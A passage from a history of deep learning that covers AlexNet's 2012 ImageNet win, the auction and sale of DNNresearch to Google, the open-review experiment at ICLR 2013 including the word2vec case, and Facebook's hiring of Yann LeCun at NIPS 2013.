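The test pictures were not identical, so small differences between the Google and Stanford columns mean little. But the Stanford group clearly got the same kind of result with far less equipment, though they did not repeat the ImageNet test. The largest network did worse than the smaller one on all three objects, which suggests that Ng was right to doubt that running existing algorithms on a larger scale would be enough.

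So by 2013 a university could afford the computing for this experiment. Repeating the experiment was also much easier than doing it first, because the Stanford group knew which design would work and Le helped them. A company could still afford many more failed attempts than a university could.

Anyone could collect YouTube thumbnails, but university researchers would have had trouble getting enough data for speech. Dean and colleagues trained their speech network on 1.1 billion labelled examples, and no university had a voice search service to supply them.

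Engineers were scarce as well. The Stanford group's first code for the most important calculation ran at less than a third of the processors' top speed, and improving it took expert knowledge of the hardware. One of the six authors, Bryan Catanzaro, worked for Nvidia, which made the processors. At Google, DistBelief handled the communication between machines, so researchers could concentrate on the network itself. Coates and colleagues hoped someone would eventually package their methods in a similar way for others to use.

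Cheaper hardware also did not narrow the gap in pay. In January 2014 Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, many of them still students. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared their salaries to those of some first-year NFL quarterbacks. Bengio stayed in Montreal and told MIT Technology Review that he did not think earning ten times more would make him happier.

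## DNNresearch: the ImageNet win, the auction and the sale to Google

In the autumn of 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest, the main one in image recognition, with a network that Krizhevsky had trained on a home computer. About two months later, four companies were bidding for their startup, DNNresearch.

### The contest and the winning network

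The contest used part of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which Google had also tested its network. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, began the collection in 2006 and paid online workers to label the pictures (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). She started the yearly contest in 2010. Entrants received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, some as hard to tell apart as breeds of dog. A photograph often shows several things but has only one label, so each program could make five guesses per picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

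Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun realised early on that a convolutional network could win, but nobody in LeCun's group wanted to work on it. In Toronto, Sutskever had the same idea. Hinton was not keen at first, but Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written fast code for training convolutional networks on graphics processors. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

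The three described the result in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network, later known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with about 60 million weights. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights across the whole picture, so those five needed only about 2.3 million. The rest were in the last three layers. With so many weights, the network could easily have memorised its training pictures.

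The researchers had two main ways of preventing overfitting. They trained on random patches of each picture and on mirror images of those patches, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also used dropout, a method Hinton's group had introduced that summer. For each training picture, dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the last layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others being active. Hinton remembers that dropout reduced the error by about one percentage point.

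The hidden units applied a simpler function than the S-shaped tanh:

f(x) = max(0, x)

The tanh curve flattens out for large inputs, and a unit on the flat part passes almost no error signal back to the layers before it. The simpler function has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh. The speed mattered because the full network took five or six days to train even with the faster units. The network was also too big for one card's memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the units on each card and connected the two only at certain layers.

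The Toronto entry had a top-five error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next team, a difference of almost 11,000 pictures on a test set of 100,000.

Hinton told Mitchell the error rate was "fifteen or sixteen depending on how you count it". The lower figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet pictures. Five networks trained only on the contest's own pictures reached 16.4%, and a single network reached about 18%, which would still have won easily.

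None of the networks used unsupervised pre-training, which Hinton's group had introduced six years earlier. The researchers wrote that they had left it out to keep the experiments simple, although they expected that adding it would help.

The paper also allows a rough comparison with Google. On the older version of ImageNet, with about 10,000 categories, a variant of the Toronto network classified 32.6% of the pictures correctly on its first guess. Google's network, which had far more weights and used far more machines, had got 19.2% right. The two groups split the pictures into training and test sets differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The design of the network evidently mattered more here than the amount of computing. Google already had the machines, so it had most to gain from people who knew how to design and train such a network.

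### How computer vision researchers reacted

Krizhevsky presented the work in October 2012 at a computer vision conference in Florence. Hsu writes that veteran researchers there were unconvinced, but LeCun, who was in the room, called it a turning point. Hinton remembers a more generous response. He told Mitchell that Andrew Zisserman of Oxford, like Malik, had been a vigorous opponent but accepted the result when he saw it.

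Both accounts could be right, because people could accept the numbers and still doubt the method. The main contest tested classification, which the panel at the 2010 NIPS workshop had already criticised as too narrow. A network that could name the main object in a photograph might still be little use for finding every car and pedestrian in a street.

Vision researchers' work over the next year is better evidence of their views than anyone's memory of what they said. Most of the leading entries in the 2013 contest were convolutional networks, and the winner's error rate was below 12%. That November, Malik and three colleagues at Berkeley reported that a network trained on ImageNet, then adjusted on a much smaller collection, could also locate objects in a scene far better than earlier methods. This answered much of the objection. Zisserman's group also took up convolutional networks, and Hinton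 admitted to Mitchell that it was "slightly irritating" how soon they were building better ones than his.

Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA had won several image contests with similar networks in 2011 and 2012. Hsu argues that these wins did not change the field because the data sets were too small, and that is probably the main reason. A sceptic could treat traffic signs as a special case, but vision researchers had built ImageNet to be difficult and had been competing on it for three years.

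Hinton thinks companies also realised that deep networks were a general method for perception, because they already knew the networks worked for speech and now saw them work for images.

### From Baidu's offer to an auction

Neither Google nor the sellers have published the bids or the contract, so accounts of the sale rely on the recollections of people who took part. The best-known account is Cade Metz's article *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, which Wired published in March 2021. Hinton told Mitchell much of the same story.

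The Chinese search company Baidu made the first approach in October 2012, when Kai Yu, who now worked there, contacted Hinton. Yu had helped to organise the 2009 ICML workshop while at NEC. Metz reports that Baidu offered about $12 million. In slides for a lecture in China, 胡 (2025) mentions only $1 million, as research funding. These could have been two successive offers, but Metz is the only source for the $12 million figure.

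Other companies also asked to hire the three researchers, or to fund or buy a company of theirs. Hinton had no idea how much they were worth. A colleague who was an expert on auctions told him that this was a good reason to hold one, since the bids would show their value. The colleague's name appears as Craig Butler in the automatic transcript of the interview, but Hinton almost certainly meant Craig Boutilier, a Toronto computer scientist who worked on auctions.

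The three then founded a company called DNNresearch, in November according to 胡. It had no other employees, no product and no business. Hinton told Mitchell that its only function was to let a buyer hire them.

They held the auction in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, where NIPS was meeting in a casino hotel. Bids came in by email, and each had to be at least $1 million higher than the last. Hinton remembers lights flashing on the ground floor whenever someone won a thousand dollars at the slot machines, while the auction went on upstairs. 胡 adds that bidders had an hour to respond and did not know who their rivals were. The slides give no source for these rules and may repeat Metz.

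The four bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then a small start-up in London. DeepMind dropped out early. By the time the price reached $44 million, only Google and Baidu were left, according to 胡.

The sellers then stopped the auction. Hinton said they could not imagine more money being useful and had begun to care much more about where they would work. He could not fly at the time, so he could not have travelled to China. He had spent that summer at Google with Jeff Dean and liked the group. They told Baidu they had received an offer they could not refuse, which Hinton said was the chance to work with Dean.

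胡 gives a final price of $50 million, while Fortune (2024) and most other accounts give $44 million. The lower figure is more reliable because it also matches Hinton's recollection.

### Whether Google could have lost

Hinton reportedly said in a public conversation with Dean at NeurIPS in 2025 that the three had chosen Google in advance. The evidence that he said this is thin. The moderator's own description, Jacobs (2025), *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, promises the inside story of the auction but doesn't mention the remark, and the same is true of a third-party summary, TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*. Hinton made a weaker claim to Mitchell, that the choice of employer became decisive only once the price was very high.

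Baidu was unlikely to win the auction. It could have offered to open a laboratory in North America, but Hinton would still have had to choose strangers over the people at Google he had just spent a summer with.

If Google and Baidu were both still prepared to bid when the sellers stopped the auction, $44 million was less than the sellers could have got. The price in an auction with rising bids normally settles at about the point where the bidder with the second-highest limit drops out. Suppose, as an invented example, that Google had been willing to pay $80 million and Baidu $60 million. Google would have won at about $60 million, so by stopping at $44 million the sellers would have given up about $16 million to be sure of the buyer they wanted.

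If the three had decided beforehand to sell to Google, the auction would have determined the price, since Google had to keep up with the other bids, but not the winner. Baidu and Microsoft would then have some reason to feel misled, because they were revealing how much they would pay in a contest they could not win. It seems more likely that the three preferred Google but had not made a decision. They probably hoped Google would stay in, and would have had to reconsider if it had dropped out at $20 million.

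Hinton's statement that the money stopped mattering is open to some doubt, since he and his students had set up a company to get more of it. But he had been careless about money before. When Carnegie Mellon offered him a job in the early 1980s, he accepted before anyone mentioned the salary, and later found that he earned $10,000 less than the next lowest-paid professor.

### Why the bidders bought a company

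In the technology industry, an acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ the people in it. According to TeamDay, Hinton and his students founded DNNresearch so that a buyer would pay them from its acquisitions budget rather than its salary budget, because "one's 10 times bigger than the other".

Split equally three ways, $44 million comes to almost $15 million each. A salary on that scale for a graduate student would exceed every pay grade in a large company, and other engineers would soon ask for more. But senior executives approve an acquisition as a single payment, and can justify it by comparing it with other acquisitions.

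The buyer also got all three people together. If companies had made them separate job offers, Krizhevsky might have gone to Microsoft and Sutskever to Google. Their work on ImageNet had depended on both of them, and Hinton told Hsu that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". A purchase could also transfer the rights to their existing work, which a job offer would not normally do.

Forming a company made an auction practical for the sellers. They could compare bids by price alone, whereas job offers differ in salary, duties, location and length, and are hard to rank by email in an hour.

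### The terms of the sale

The best document from the time is the University of Toronto's press release of 12 March 2013, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*. It gives no price and does not mention an auction or any other bidder. It says that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the university and the company. For Google, he would work at its Toronto office and, for several months a year, at its headquarters in California.

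This dual appointment lasted ten years. Hinton said in an interview with a historian of AI, published as Galanos and Hinton (2024), that he had worked half time for Google from 2013 until the end of April 2023. In addition to offering money, Google had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's, Peter Norvig told MIT Technology Review.

The university also gained financially. According to its press release, the deal would support Hinton's graduate students in Toronto while protecting their "research autonomy under academic freedom". This wording suggests that Google could not tell the students what to work on, but it is the university's own description, in a release meant to present the deal favourably. Google had also recently given Hinton's group $600,000 for work on neural networks, more than the original annual budget of the whole CIFAR programme.

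Sven Dickinson, who chaired the computer science department, called the sale a great opportunity for the department. Hinton told Mitchell that in about 2012 or 2013 the same department refused to hire Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students, because its AI group thought it already had enough people in neural networks. Salakhutdinov took a post in statistics at Toronto and later left for Carnegie Mellon. Hinton saw the refusal as a sign that his department was among the last to accept that neural networks worked. But the group also wanted people in computational linguistics and knowledge representation, and universities normally spread posts across subjects.

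No Canadian company was among the bidders. TeamDay reports that Hinton had earlier offered the speech recognition work to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, for free and with an intern to install it. The company replied that it was not interested in speech recognition.

Google also acquired the rights to the winning program. In 2020 Hsu asked Krizhevsky whether the Computer History Museum could publish the source code, and Krizhevsky referred him to Hinton because Google owned it. After five years of negotiations, the museum released the code in March 2025. Dean said in the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) that Google was "delighted to contribute" it. By then, many researchers had used versions that others rebuilt from the published paper. These worked just as well for most purposes, so Google's ownership of the original code did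 little to stop people from using the method.

Google also holds a patent on dropout. It lists Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and another Toronto student, Nitish Srivastava, as inventors, and stems from an application filed in late December 2012, a few weeks after the auction. The group had already described dropout publicly in July, but American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply. Microsoft had similarly applied for a patent on training networks layer by layer. A company could publish a method, or hire people who had published it, and still claim legal rights over its use.

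### Baidu after the auction

Baidu announced its Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013, about a month after losing the auction, and put Yu in charge of the work. Yu was well placed to judge how much the Toronto group had achieved, because his team at NEC, working with the University of Illinois, had won the first ImageNet contest in 2010. That team had used largely hand-designed features, and its error rate was almost twice Toronto's.

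That spring the institute opened a small laboratory in Cupertino, California, which let researchers join Baidu without moving to China. It opened too late to influence Hinton. Ng joined Baidu in May 2014.

It is hard to know how much of this the auction caused. Yu had recognised the importance of the ImageNet result before the auction, and Baidu might well have founded an institute even if it had won. But losing left the company with no new researchers and a budget it had been prepared to spend on them.

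The worldwide AI arms race began before the auction, which 胡 calls its start. Microsoft had brought in Hinton's students as interns in 2010, and Google had begun its own group in 2011. In the auction, Baidu saw the bidding rise to $44 million for three people, two of them still students. That gave its executives good evidence of what a competitor would pay for deep learning researchers, though the public did not learn the price in March 2013.

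## ICLR 2013: a new conference with public reviewing

In January 2013, a month after the auction at Lake Tahoe, researchers submitted the first papers to a new conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Bengio and LeCun, the general chairs, wanted to give the subject a regular meeting place and to change how researchers reviewed and published papers.

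### Why the field wanted its own conference

Representation learning means learning useful features from data instead of designing them by hand. Researchers applied it to images, speech, audio and text, but they had "no common venue", according to ICLR's *Call for Papers*. Workshops at NIPS and ICML had brought some of them together but had not offered full publication. The organisers defined the subject broadly enough to include kernel learning, and one of the papers they chose for a talk that year was about kernels.

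The interest in reviewing came mostly from LeCun. In his 2009 pamphlet *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, he argued that highly selective conferences favoured small improvements to established methods and delayed new ideas by months or years. He also criticised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Because nobody sees a rejected paper, he wrote, authors risk little by submitting half-finished work, which overloads reviewers.

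His main example was SIFT, David Lowe's method for finding distinctive points in an image so that a program can match them in another image. Lowe designed the method by hand, and LeCun hoped learned features would replace methods of this kind. Two leading vision conferences rejected early versions of the paper in about 1997 and 1998, and one of them accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. Lowe decided that vision researchers were not interested and applied for a patent. The journal version came out in 2004, and LeCun says it became the most cited paper in engineering the following year.

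Other researchers had similar complaints. Alan Yuille, who worked on computer vision, told LeCun that conferences accepted his mediocre papers and repeatedly rejected his novel ones. In a survey of ICML 2012 participants, one respondent wrote that really novel papers were "almost always rejected". But authors are poor judges of their own rejected work, and a reader of LeCun's proposal objected that SIFT was only an anecdote. Any selective system will reject some good papers, and judging whether it rejects too many also requires knowing how many bad papers it keeps out.

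### What LeCun proposed

Under LeCun's plan, an author would post a finished paper to a public repository such as arXiv, where anyone could read and cite it immediately. What he called "reviewing entities" would then judge it. An entity could be a journal's editorial board, a conference committee, a few people with a shared interest or a single person. It could review any paper at any time, even if the author hadn't asked, and several entities could endorse the same paper. Authors could request a review from only one entity at a time, and it would have about two weeks to accept or refuse the request.

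The reviews would appear beside the paper, signed or unsigned, and other researchers could cite them like any publication. Readers would rate the reviews, giving each reviewer a score that LeCun called "karma". He expected people to put it on their CVs eventually. He compared the system to a stock exchange in which papers were the securities and reviewing entities the investors. An entity that recognised an important paper early would gain reputation, so entities would compete to find good papers.

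The central idea was to separate publication from judgement. When a conference wrongly rejects a paper that only its reviewers have seen, the idea may stay hidden for a year, and somebody else may publish it first. An author whose paper is already public and dated loses some attention after a wrong rejection but keeps the credit.

### Whether visible names favour the famous

A paper on arXiv carries its authors' names, so its reviewers know whose work they are judging. LeCun called the resulting advantage for well-known authors "clearly the main issue with this proposal". When NIPS held a discussion of his plan, the machine learning researcher Hanna Wallach said double-blind review was particularly important for people who were unknown or worked at an unknown institution, according to Langford's *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*.

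LeCun answered in the pamphlet and in the comments below Langford's post. He said that physicists and mathematicians had used arXiv for years, and that good papers by unknown authors had gained attention there. He thought reviewers would struggle to get away with blatant bias if everyone could read their reviews. He also pointed out that hiding names leaves other biases in place. A reviewer can still notice that the author is not a native English speaker, that the paper does not cite the reviewer's own work, or that it uses an unfashionable word such as "neural".

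The last point is good, and the NIPS acceptance figures from 2000 support it. The rest of the answer is weaker. Successful papers by unknown physicists are not evidence about the papers that nobody noticed. Public reviews may discourage blatant bias, but a reviewer who trusts a famous name slightly more can still write a reasonable review, so the bias would show only in a comparison of many reviews.

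LeCun's pamphlet also contains evidence against his argument. He writes that he had several times seen a little-known author publish an idea and a prominent American researcher later reinvent it. A third researcher then points out the earlier paper in print, but everyone keeps citing the American. LeCun says this happens because it is dangerous to contradict someone who may review your next grant application. He expected that a comment attached to the paper would be harder to ignore, and he was probably right. But someone would still have to write the comment, and ICLR required members of the public to use their real names.

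### From arXiv to Scottsdale

Authors had to post their papers on arXiv by 15 January 2013 and then submit the link through a new website called OpenReview. Soergel, Saunders and McCallum built the site at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and describe it in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (2013). The software treats each step of reviewing as a message from one party to another. One type of message gives the recipient permission to read a document, and another reveals who wrote it. Organisers can set up almost any policy, from complete secrecy to complete openness, by deciding who receives which message and when.

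The program committee assigned reviewers to each paper, as at other conferences. Each review went online as soon as it was finished, marked as official but without the reviewer's name. The site hid the other reviews from official reviewers until they had submitted their own, although they could presumably have logged out and read them. Anyone could comment or ask the program chairs for permission to become an official, anonymous reviewer. After what Soergel and colleagues call a "spirited discussion", the chairs and the website's developers decided not to let public commenters be anonymous.

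Authors could reply to reviewers and revise their papers as often as they liked. Cédric Bény, for example, submitted a paper comparing deep learning with the renormalization group, a set of methods physicists use to study how a system's behaviour depends on the scale at which they observe it. According to a copy of the site's records on the AI platform Hugging Face, a reviewer complained in early March that Bény described his models too vaguely and included no experiments. Ten days later Bény posted a new version with a rewritten explanation and agreed that testing the idea was the next step. Aaron Courville of Montreal, one of the three program chairs, then publicly asked the reviewer whether the new version helped.

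Courville sent that message on 16 March, though the committee had planned to finish its decisions by the 15th. Bény's paper did not get into the main conference, but LeCun left a signed comment in April suggesting a connection between the physicists' method and the pooling of neighbouring results in deep networks. In February 2014, another reader added a reference to earlier work.

The conference took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, from 2 to 4 May, alongside the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS (ICLR, *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, 2013). Researchers could submit longer versions of selected papers to a special issue of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They could submit rejected papers elsewhere, but the reviews stayed online.

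ICLR also had a workshop track for papers of two or three pages on very recent work. The organisers intended it to continue the tradition of the invitation-only Snowbird workshop, but anyone could submit. Reviewing was light, and authors could later publish the same work elsewhere.

### How much of the proposal ICLR adopted

ICLR's *Publication Model*, the page that explained the rules to authors, repeats the opening of LeCun's pamphlet almost word for word. It even keeps an unfinished note to himself about famous examples. The conference itself was less radical than the pamphlet:

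| LeCun's proposal | ICLR 2013 |
|---|---|
| Authors publish before review | Yes, on arXiv |
| Anyone can read the reviews | Yes |
| Authors can revise at any time | Yes, but the committee might ignore changes made after its decision date |
| Many competing groups can review and endorse a paper | No, one committee decided |
| Review can happen at any time | Comments could, but official reviews had a deadline |
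| Reviewers earn a public score | No |

The competing groups were the most original part of the plan, and without them there was no market. In 2013, an author who wanted a conference publication still depended on a few reviewers and one committee. The author gained in practice because the paper was already public and stayed public whatever they decided.

Leaving out the rest was probably sensible, because a market in reviews is useful only if many groups take part, and nobody had shown that researchers would review without an editor asking them to. LeCun thought the way to get people to use the system was to make it compulsory at a couple of major conferences. Founding ICLR let him and Bengio impose part of it without first persuading NIPS.

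Langford had suggested a more gradual approach, making one change each year. The first change was for authors to post their papers on arXiv and also send reviewers a copy without names. A determined reviewer could still look up the names, but they would not appear on the reviewer's copy. ICLR adopted the arXiv posting but did not give reviewers anonymous copies.

### The first year's results

Soergel and colleagues report that authors submitted 67 papers, which received 178 reviews, or between two and three each. Authors posted 119 responses, and the anonymous reviewers added 19 follow-up comments. Participants made 20 comments on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Nine papers received comments from people with no other connection to the conference. One of these people found an important error in a proof, which the authors then corrected.

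The public took part only a little. Most of the discussion was between authors and official reviewers, who would have had a similar exchange in private at another conference. The corrected proof was a benefit, but one corrected error does not show that open reviewing catches more mistakes than closed reviewing.

The ordinary exchanges were useful partly because anyone could read them. Danqi Chen and three colleagues at Stanford submitted a workshop paper on predicting missing facts in a database. A reviewer asked why they had not used the same test data as an earlier study. They replied that about 80% of that study's test examples also appeared in its training data, so a program could score well by memorising them. At most conferences only the reviewers and organisers would have seen this reply, but at ICLR anyone thinking of using the data could learn of the problem.

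In another example from the records on Hugging Face, LeCun's own group had submitted a paper on labelling every pixel in pictures of rooms, and a reviewer asked how the method compared with an earlier, award-winning network. The group added a reference to the work of Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA. LeCun had hoped for this kind of correction, and it credited a laboratory whose director had long complained that LeCun's circle did not cite it. But the reviewer was anonymous, so the example doesn't show that people would make such corrections under their own names.

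Yuille also submitted a paper, with Roozbeh Mottaghi, on describing objects as combinations of shared parts. They admitted to a reviewer that it was conjectural and said they had sent it to "this new type of conference" for that reason. The committee chose it for a talk. This is consistent with ICLR being more open to untested ideas, although Yuille was already well known and was one of the invited speakers.

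ICLR 2013 accepted 23 papers to its conference track. The dblp bibliography's *ICLR 2013* (2013) lists 13 talks and 10 posters, while Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* lists 14 talks and nine posters. Paper Copilot also lists 32 workshop papers and 12 rejections, for a total of 67 papers. Dividing 23 by 67 doesn't give the conference track's acceptance rate, because some authors applied only to the workshop track. Fewer than one paper in five got into neither track, which may be one reason the discussions were so friendly.

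Bengio or LeCun, the general chairs, was an author of seven of the 23 conference papers. Paper Copilot lists seven submissions by Bengio and six by LeCun across both tracks, so about half of their papers reached the conference track, compared with 30% of everyone else's. The numbers are small, and both men led strong groups that had worked on the subject for years, so it would be unfair to infer favouritism. But because the reviewers knew the authors' names, we can't separate the effect of the papers' quality from that of the chairs' reputation.

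The organisers declared the experiment an "unmitigated success" before the survey of participants was complete. In 2016, Wang, Rath and colleagues summarised the survey's results in *Open Peer Review*. Participants thought that open reviewing had improved the papers and made reviewers more constructive and diplomatic. They considered the decisions fair, and the experience had made authors less anxious about public reviews. Participants disagreed about whether reviewers should remain anonymous.

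These results are encouraging, but they come only from people who chose to take part in ICLR. Before the conference existed, a commenter on Langford's blog worried that rejected papers and scathing reviews would follow students through their careers. Langford thought students should worry more about going unnoticed, because researchers are judged by their best work. The survey can't settle that disagreement, because it would have missed any students who were scared away from ICLR.

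### The case of word2vec

The most famous paper submitted that year came from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen et al., 2013) proposed two fast ways to represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. These methods are now better known as word2vec. The authors included Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean of Google Brain.

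One of the two models, called skip-gram, learns by predicting which words appear near a given word. Each word has one vector, v, for when it is the given word and another, u, for when it is a neighbour. The model estimates the probability of finding word o near word i as

p(o | i) = exp(uₒ · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. Training changes the vectors to give a higher probability to the words that really do occur nearby. "Coffee" and "tea" have many of the same neighbours, so their vectors end up close together. The model has no hidden layer with a nonlinear function, which makes it quick to train on very large amounts of text. It was therefore not deep learning in the usual sense, but it fitted the conference's subject perfectly.

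The familiar account, in which ICLR's reviewers failed to recognise a breakthrough, is partly wrong. Mikolov has described the outcome as a rejection. A forum post titled *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* says that reviewers gave the paper the lowest ratings and that it later won a "test of time" award from NeurIPS in 2023. The claim about the ratings needs better evidence than a forum post written more than ten years later.

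ICLR did not accept the paper for its conference track, but dblp lists it as a poster in the workshop track. For authors who wanted a full publication, that was a rejection, though a milder one than the story suggests. Mikolov and colleagues replaced the January version with a much longer one on 7 March. Many reviews of other papers date from late February and the first days of March, so this paper's reviewers may well have based their first opinions on the shorter version.

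The award went to a different paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, in which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues improved skip-gram. It was presented at NIPS in December 2013. Ilya Sutskever had joined Google when it bought DNNresearch. The sum in the formula above is slow to compute for a large vocabulary, so the researchers used a training objective that needed less computation and skipped many occurrences of very common words. They also learned vectors for phrases. NIPS had begun to publish the reviews of papers it accepted, and the first reviewer on NeurIPS's page for the paper called it "a good paper".

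That reviewer described the new work as an extension of the skip-gram model from earlier in the year. Other researchers could build on the first paper within months, even though it had missed the main conference. This supports LeCun's argument for posting papers first, since the committee's decision did little to slow the spread of the idea. However, the case cannot settle the objection about famous names, because a paper from Google with Dean among its authors was always likely to be read.

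### What has changed since 2013

By 2016 the reviews had become a useful resource for students. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego with one accepted and one rejected paper, described that year's conference in *The ICLR Experiment* (KDnuggets, 2016). Lipton had read at most 20 reviews in over two years of study, and could now read nearly 900. Students could learn from them what reviewers found unconvincing, which they normally learned only when their own papers were rejected.

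Public comments had worked less well. Most papers received none, and several people asked Lipton to comment on theirs, presumably hoping for praise. ICLR had also let commenters give papers star ratings, which Lipton thought could bias the official reviewers. The reviewing seemed fair to Lipton, but there was still a case for hiding authors' names, because it would be hard to know how objective ICLR was without blind conferences for comparison.

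ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers with its 2018 conference, eventually siding with LeCun's critics on the objection he considered the most serious. Papers, anonymous reviews and replies still appear on OpenReview before the decision. Soergel and colleagues had suggested a very similar combination in 2013, with the authors' names revealed after the decision. Authors may still post signed copies on arXiv, so the protection is incomplete, but reviewers no longer have to see whether a paper has a famous author.

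The conference has also become much larger, with more than 19,000 papers submitted for 2026. There were about 44,800 reviews in 2025, roughly 250 times as many as in 2013, according to the ICLR blog. In the 2025 review process, the organisers tested an AI system that suggested improvements to reviewers. They randomly assigned half of the reviews to receive its feedback, and reviewers revised about 27% of those reviews. The system had no measurable effect on which papers ICLR accepted.

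Researchers also compete to organise workshops at ICLR. For 2026 they submitted 135 valid proposals, and the organisers accepted 40, the number they had rooms for.

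## Facebook and DeepMind at NIPS 2013

Seven months after the first ICLR, many of the same researchers met at Lake Tahoe for the NIPS workshops. On 9 December 2013, Facebook announced that LeCun would direct its new artificial intelligence laboratory. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came to the deep learning workshop to answer questions. At the same workshop, a researcher from the London start-up DeepMind described a program that had learned to play video games. Google bought DeepMind seven weeks later.

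### How Facebook hired LeCun

Facebook already used machine learning to place adverts, rank the items in its news feed and suggest friends, according to The Conversation. It formed a deep learning group only in September 2013. The next month Zuckerberg said on an earnings call that the group would do research "using all of the knowledge that people have shared on Facebook", as AFP reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013). The Conversation called the new laboratory Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of DNNresearch. That is plausible, though by then Microsoft and Baidu had given Facebook much the same reason to act.

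Soon afterwards, LeCun described his hiring in an interview for the NYU Center for Data Science, which he had founded. Facebook first called him and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, then asked LeCun whether he would like to join. LeCun said he was happy at New York University, where he worked on things he could not do in industry, such as robotics and computational neuroscience, and he did not want to leave New York. He suggested other people for Facebook to talk to. When Zuckerberg called about starting a research lab, LeCun repeated that he would not leave the university or the city. They later met in California, and Facebook accepted both conditions.

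The only job offer LeCun mentions is the one he received. Bengio, who stayed at his university, told MIT Technology Review that as an academic he could choose what to work on and consider very long-term goals. He still received grants from companies that saw they would soon run out of people to recruit. He planned to increase his number of graduate students from four to 15 that year.

Under the dual appointment, LeCun remained a part-time professor, kept his students and postdoctoral researchers, and continued to teach. He stepped down as director of the data science centre. He expected his university group to work more on principles and less on applications, presumably because Facebook was a better place for applications.

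The laboratory had three sites, in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. The New York office was at 770 Broadway, a short walk from LeCun's department. LeCun gave mostly recruiting reasons for the location. He said New York had several new university centres for data science and many people with experience of industrial research, and some Europeans would move there but not to California. Rob Fergus, a colleague of LeCun's at the university, also joined the laboratory.

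Facebook also recruited Marc'Aurelio Ranzato early on, according to the GigaOm story *Facebook hires NYU deep learning expert to run its new AI lab* (2013). The company was hiring from the same small group of researchers as everyone else, and Ranzato had already worked for LeCun, Hinton and Google.

LeCun has since described open publication as a third condition of taking the job. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two, which he mentioned in the interview at the time. In a much later interview with The Next Web, he said he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the laboratory, and according to the article he immediately made open research central to his plans. That sounds more like a decision he made as director than a promise he had obtained beforehand. Either way, Facebook must have known his views, since he had argued for years that researchers should post their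 papers before peer review.

### Zuckerberg's question session

The deep learning workshop's programme listed a question session with Zuckerberg from 3:00 to 3:30 p.m., and he then joined a panel discussion. *Highlights of NIPS 2013* (2013), an attendee's account, reports that the workshop seemed at least twice as big as the year before and was full for most of the day. So many people came for Zuckerberg that a neighbouring workshop stopped and lent its room for the overflow.

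Some of the audience asked Mark Zuckerberg about the dangers of holding so much data on so many people, and about what Facebook did for society. Two attendees who disliked the visit thought he dodged these questions expertly. According to Max Welling, one of the conference's two chairs, Zuckerberg also said that Facebook had built the best face recognition system ever in under three months.

Zuckerberg was also there to recruit. The Conversation reported that he gave a small reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement and spent the rest of his time looking for staff. LeCun's announcement ended with the words "And we are hiring!" Drobnis (2013) reproduced it for the Computing Community Consortium in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*.

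Companies had been part of NIPS since Bell Labs helped to start it. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2013* page lists Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft Research among that year's sponsors. The machine learning researcher Mikio Braun (2013), in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, pointed out that many company employees were long-standing members of the community, but he thought Zuckerberg's visit crossed a threshold because Zuckerberg was not "one of those ML guys in the back". Braun did not attend that year and relied on what others posted online, though he had first been to the conference in 2001. He had also seen company hiring firsthand, as the Berlin fashion retailer Zalando had hired practically a whole year's worth of new PhDs from his laboratory.

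### The argument about the visit

Two days after the session, Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, and a co-author named Sergey published a blog post, *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013). They had no objection to company researchers who came to present work, because any student could walk up and question them. But Zuckerberg was on stage with no research to present, and there were armed guards at the door. The conference was also full of rumours about private meetings and secret acquisitions, and they had never been to an academic meeting with so much talk of getting rich. They wrote that the NIPS organisers should have declined to endorse what looked like a glamorous recruiting visit.

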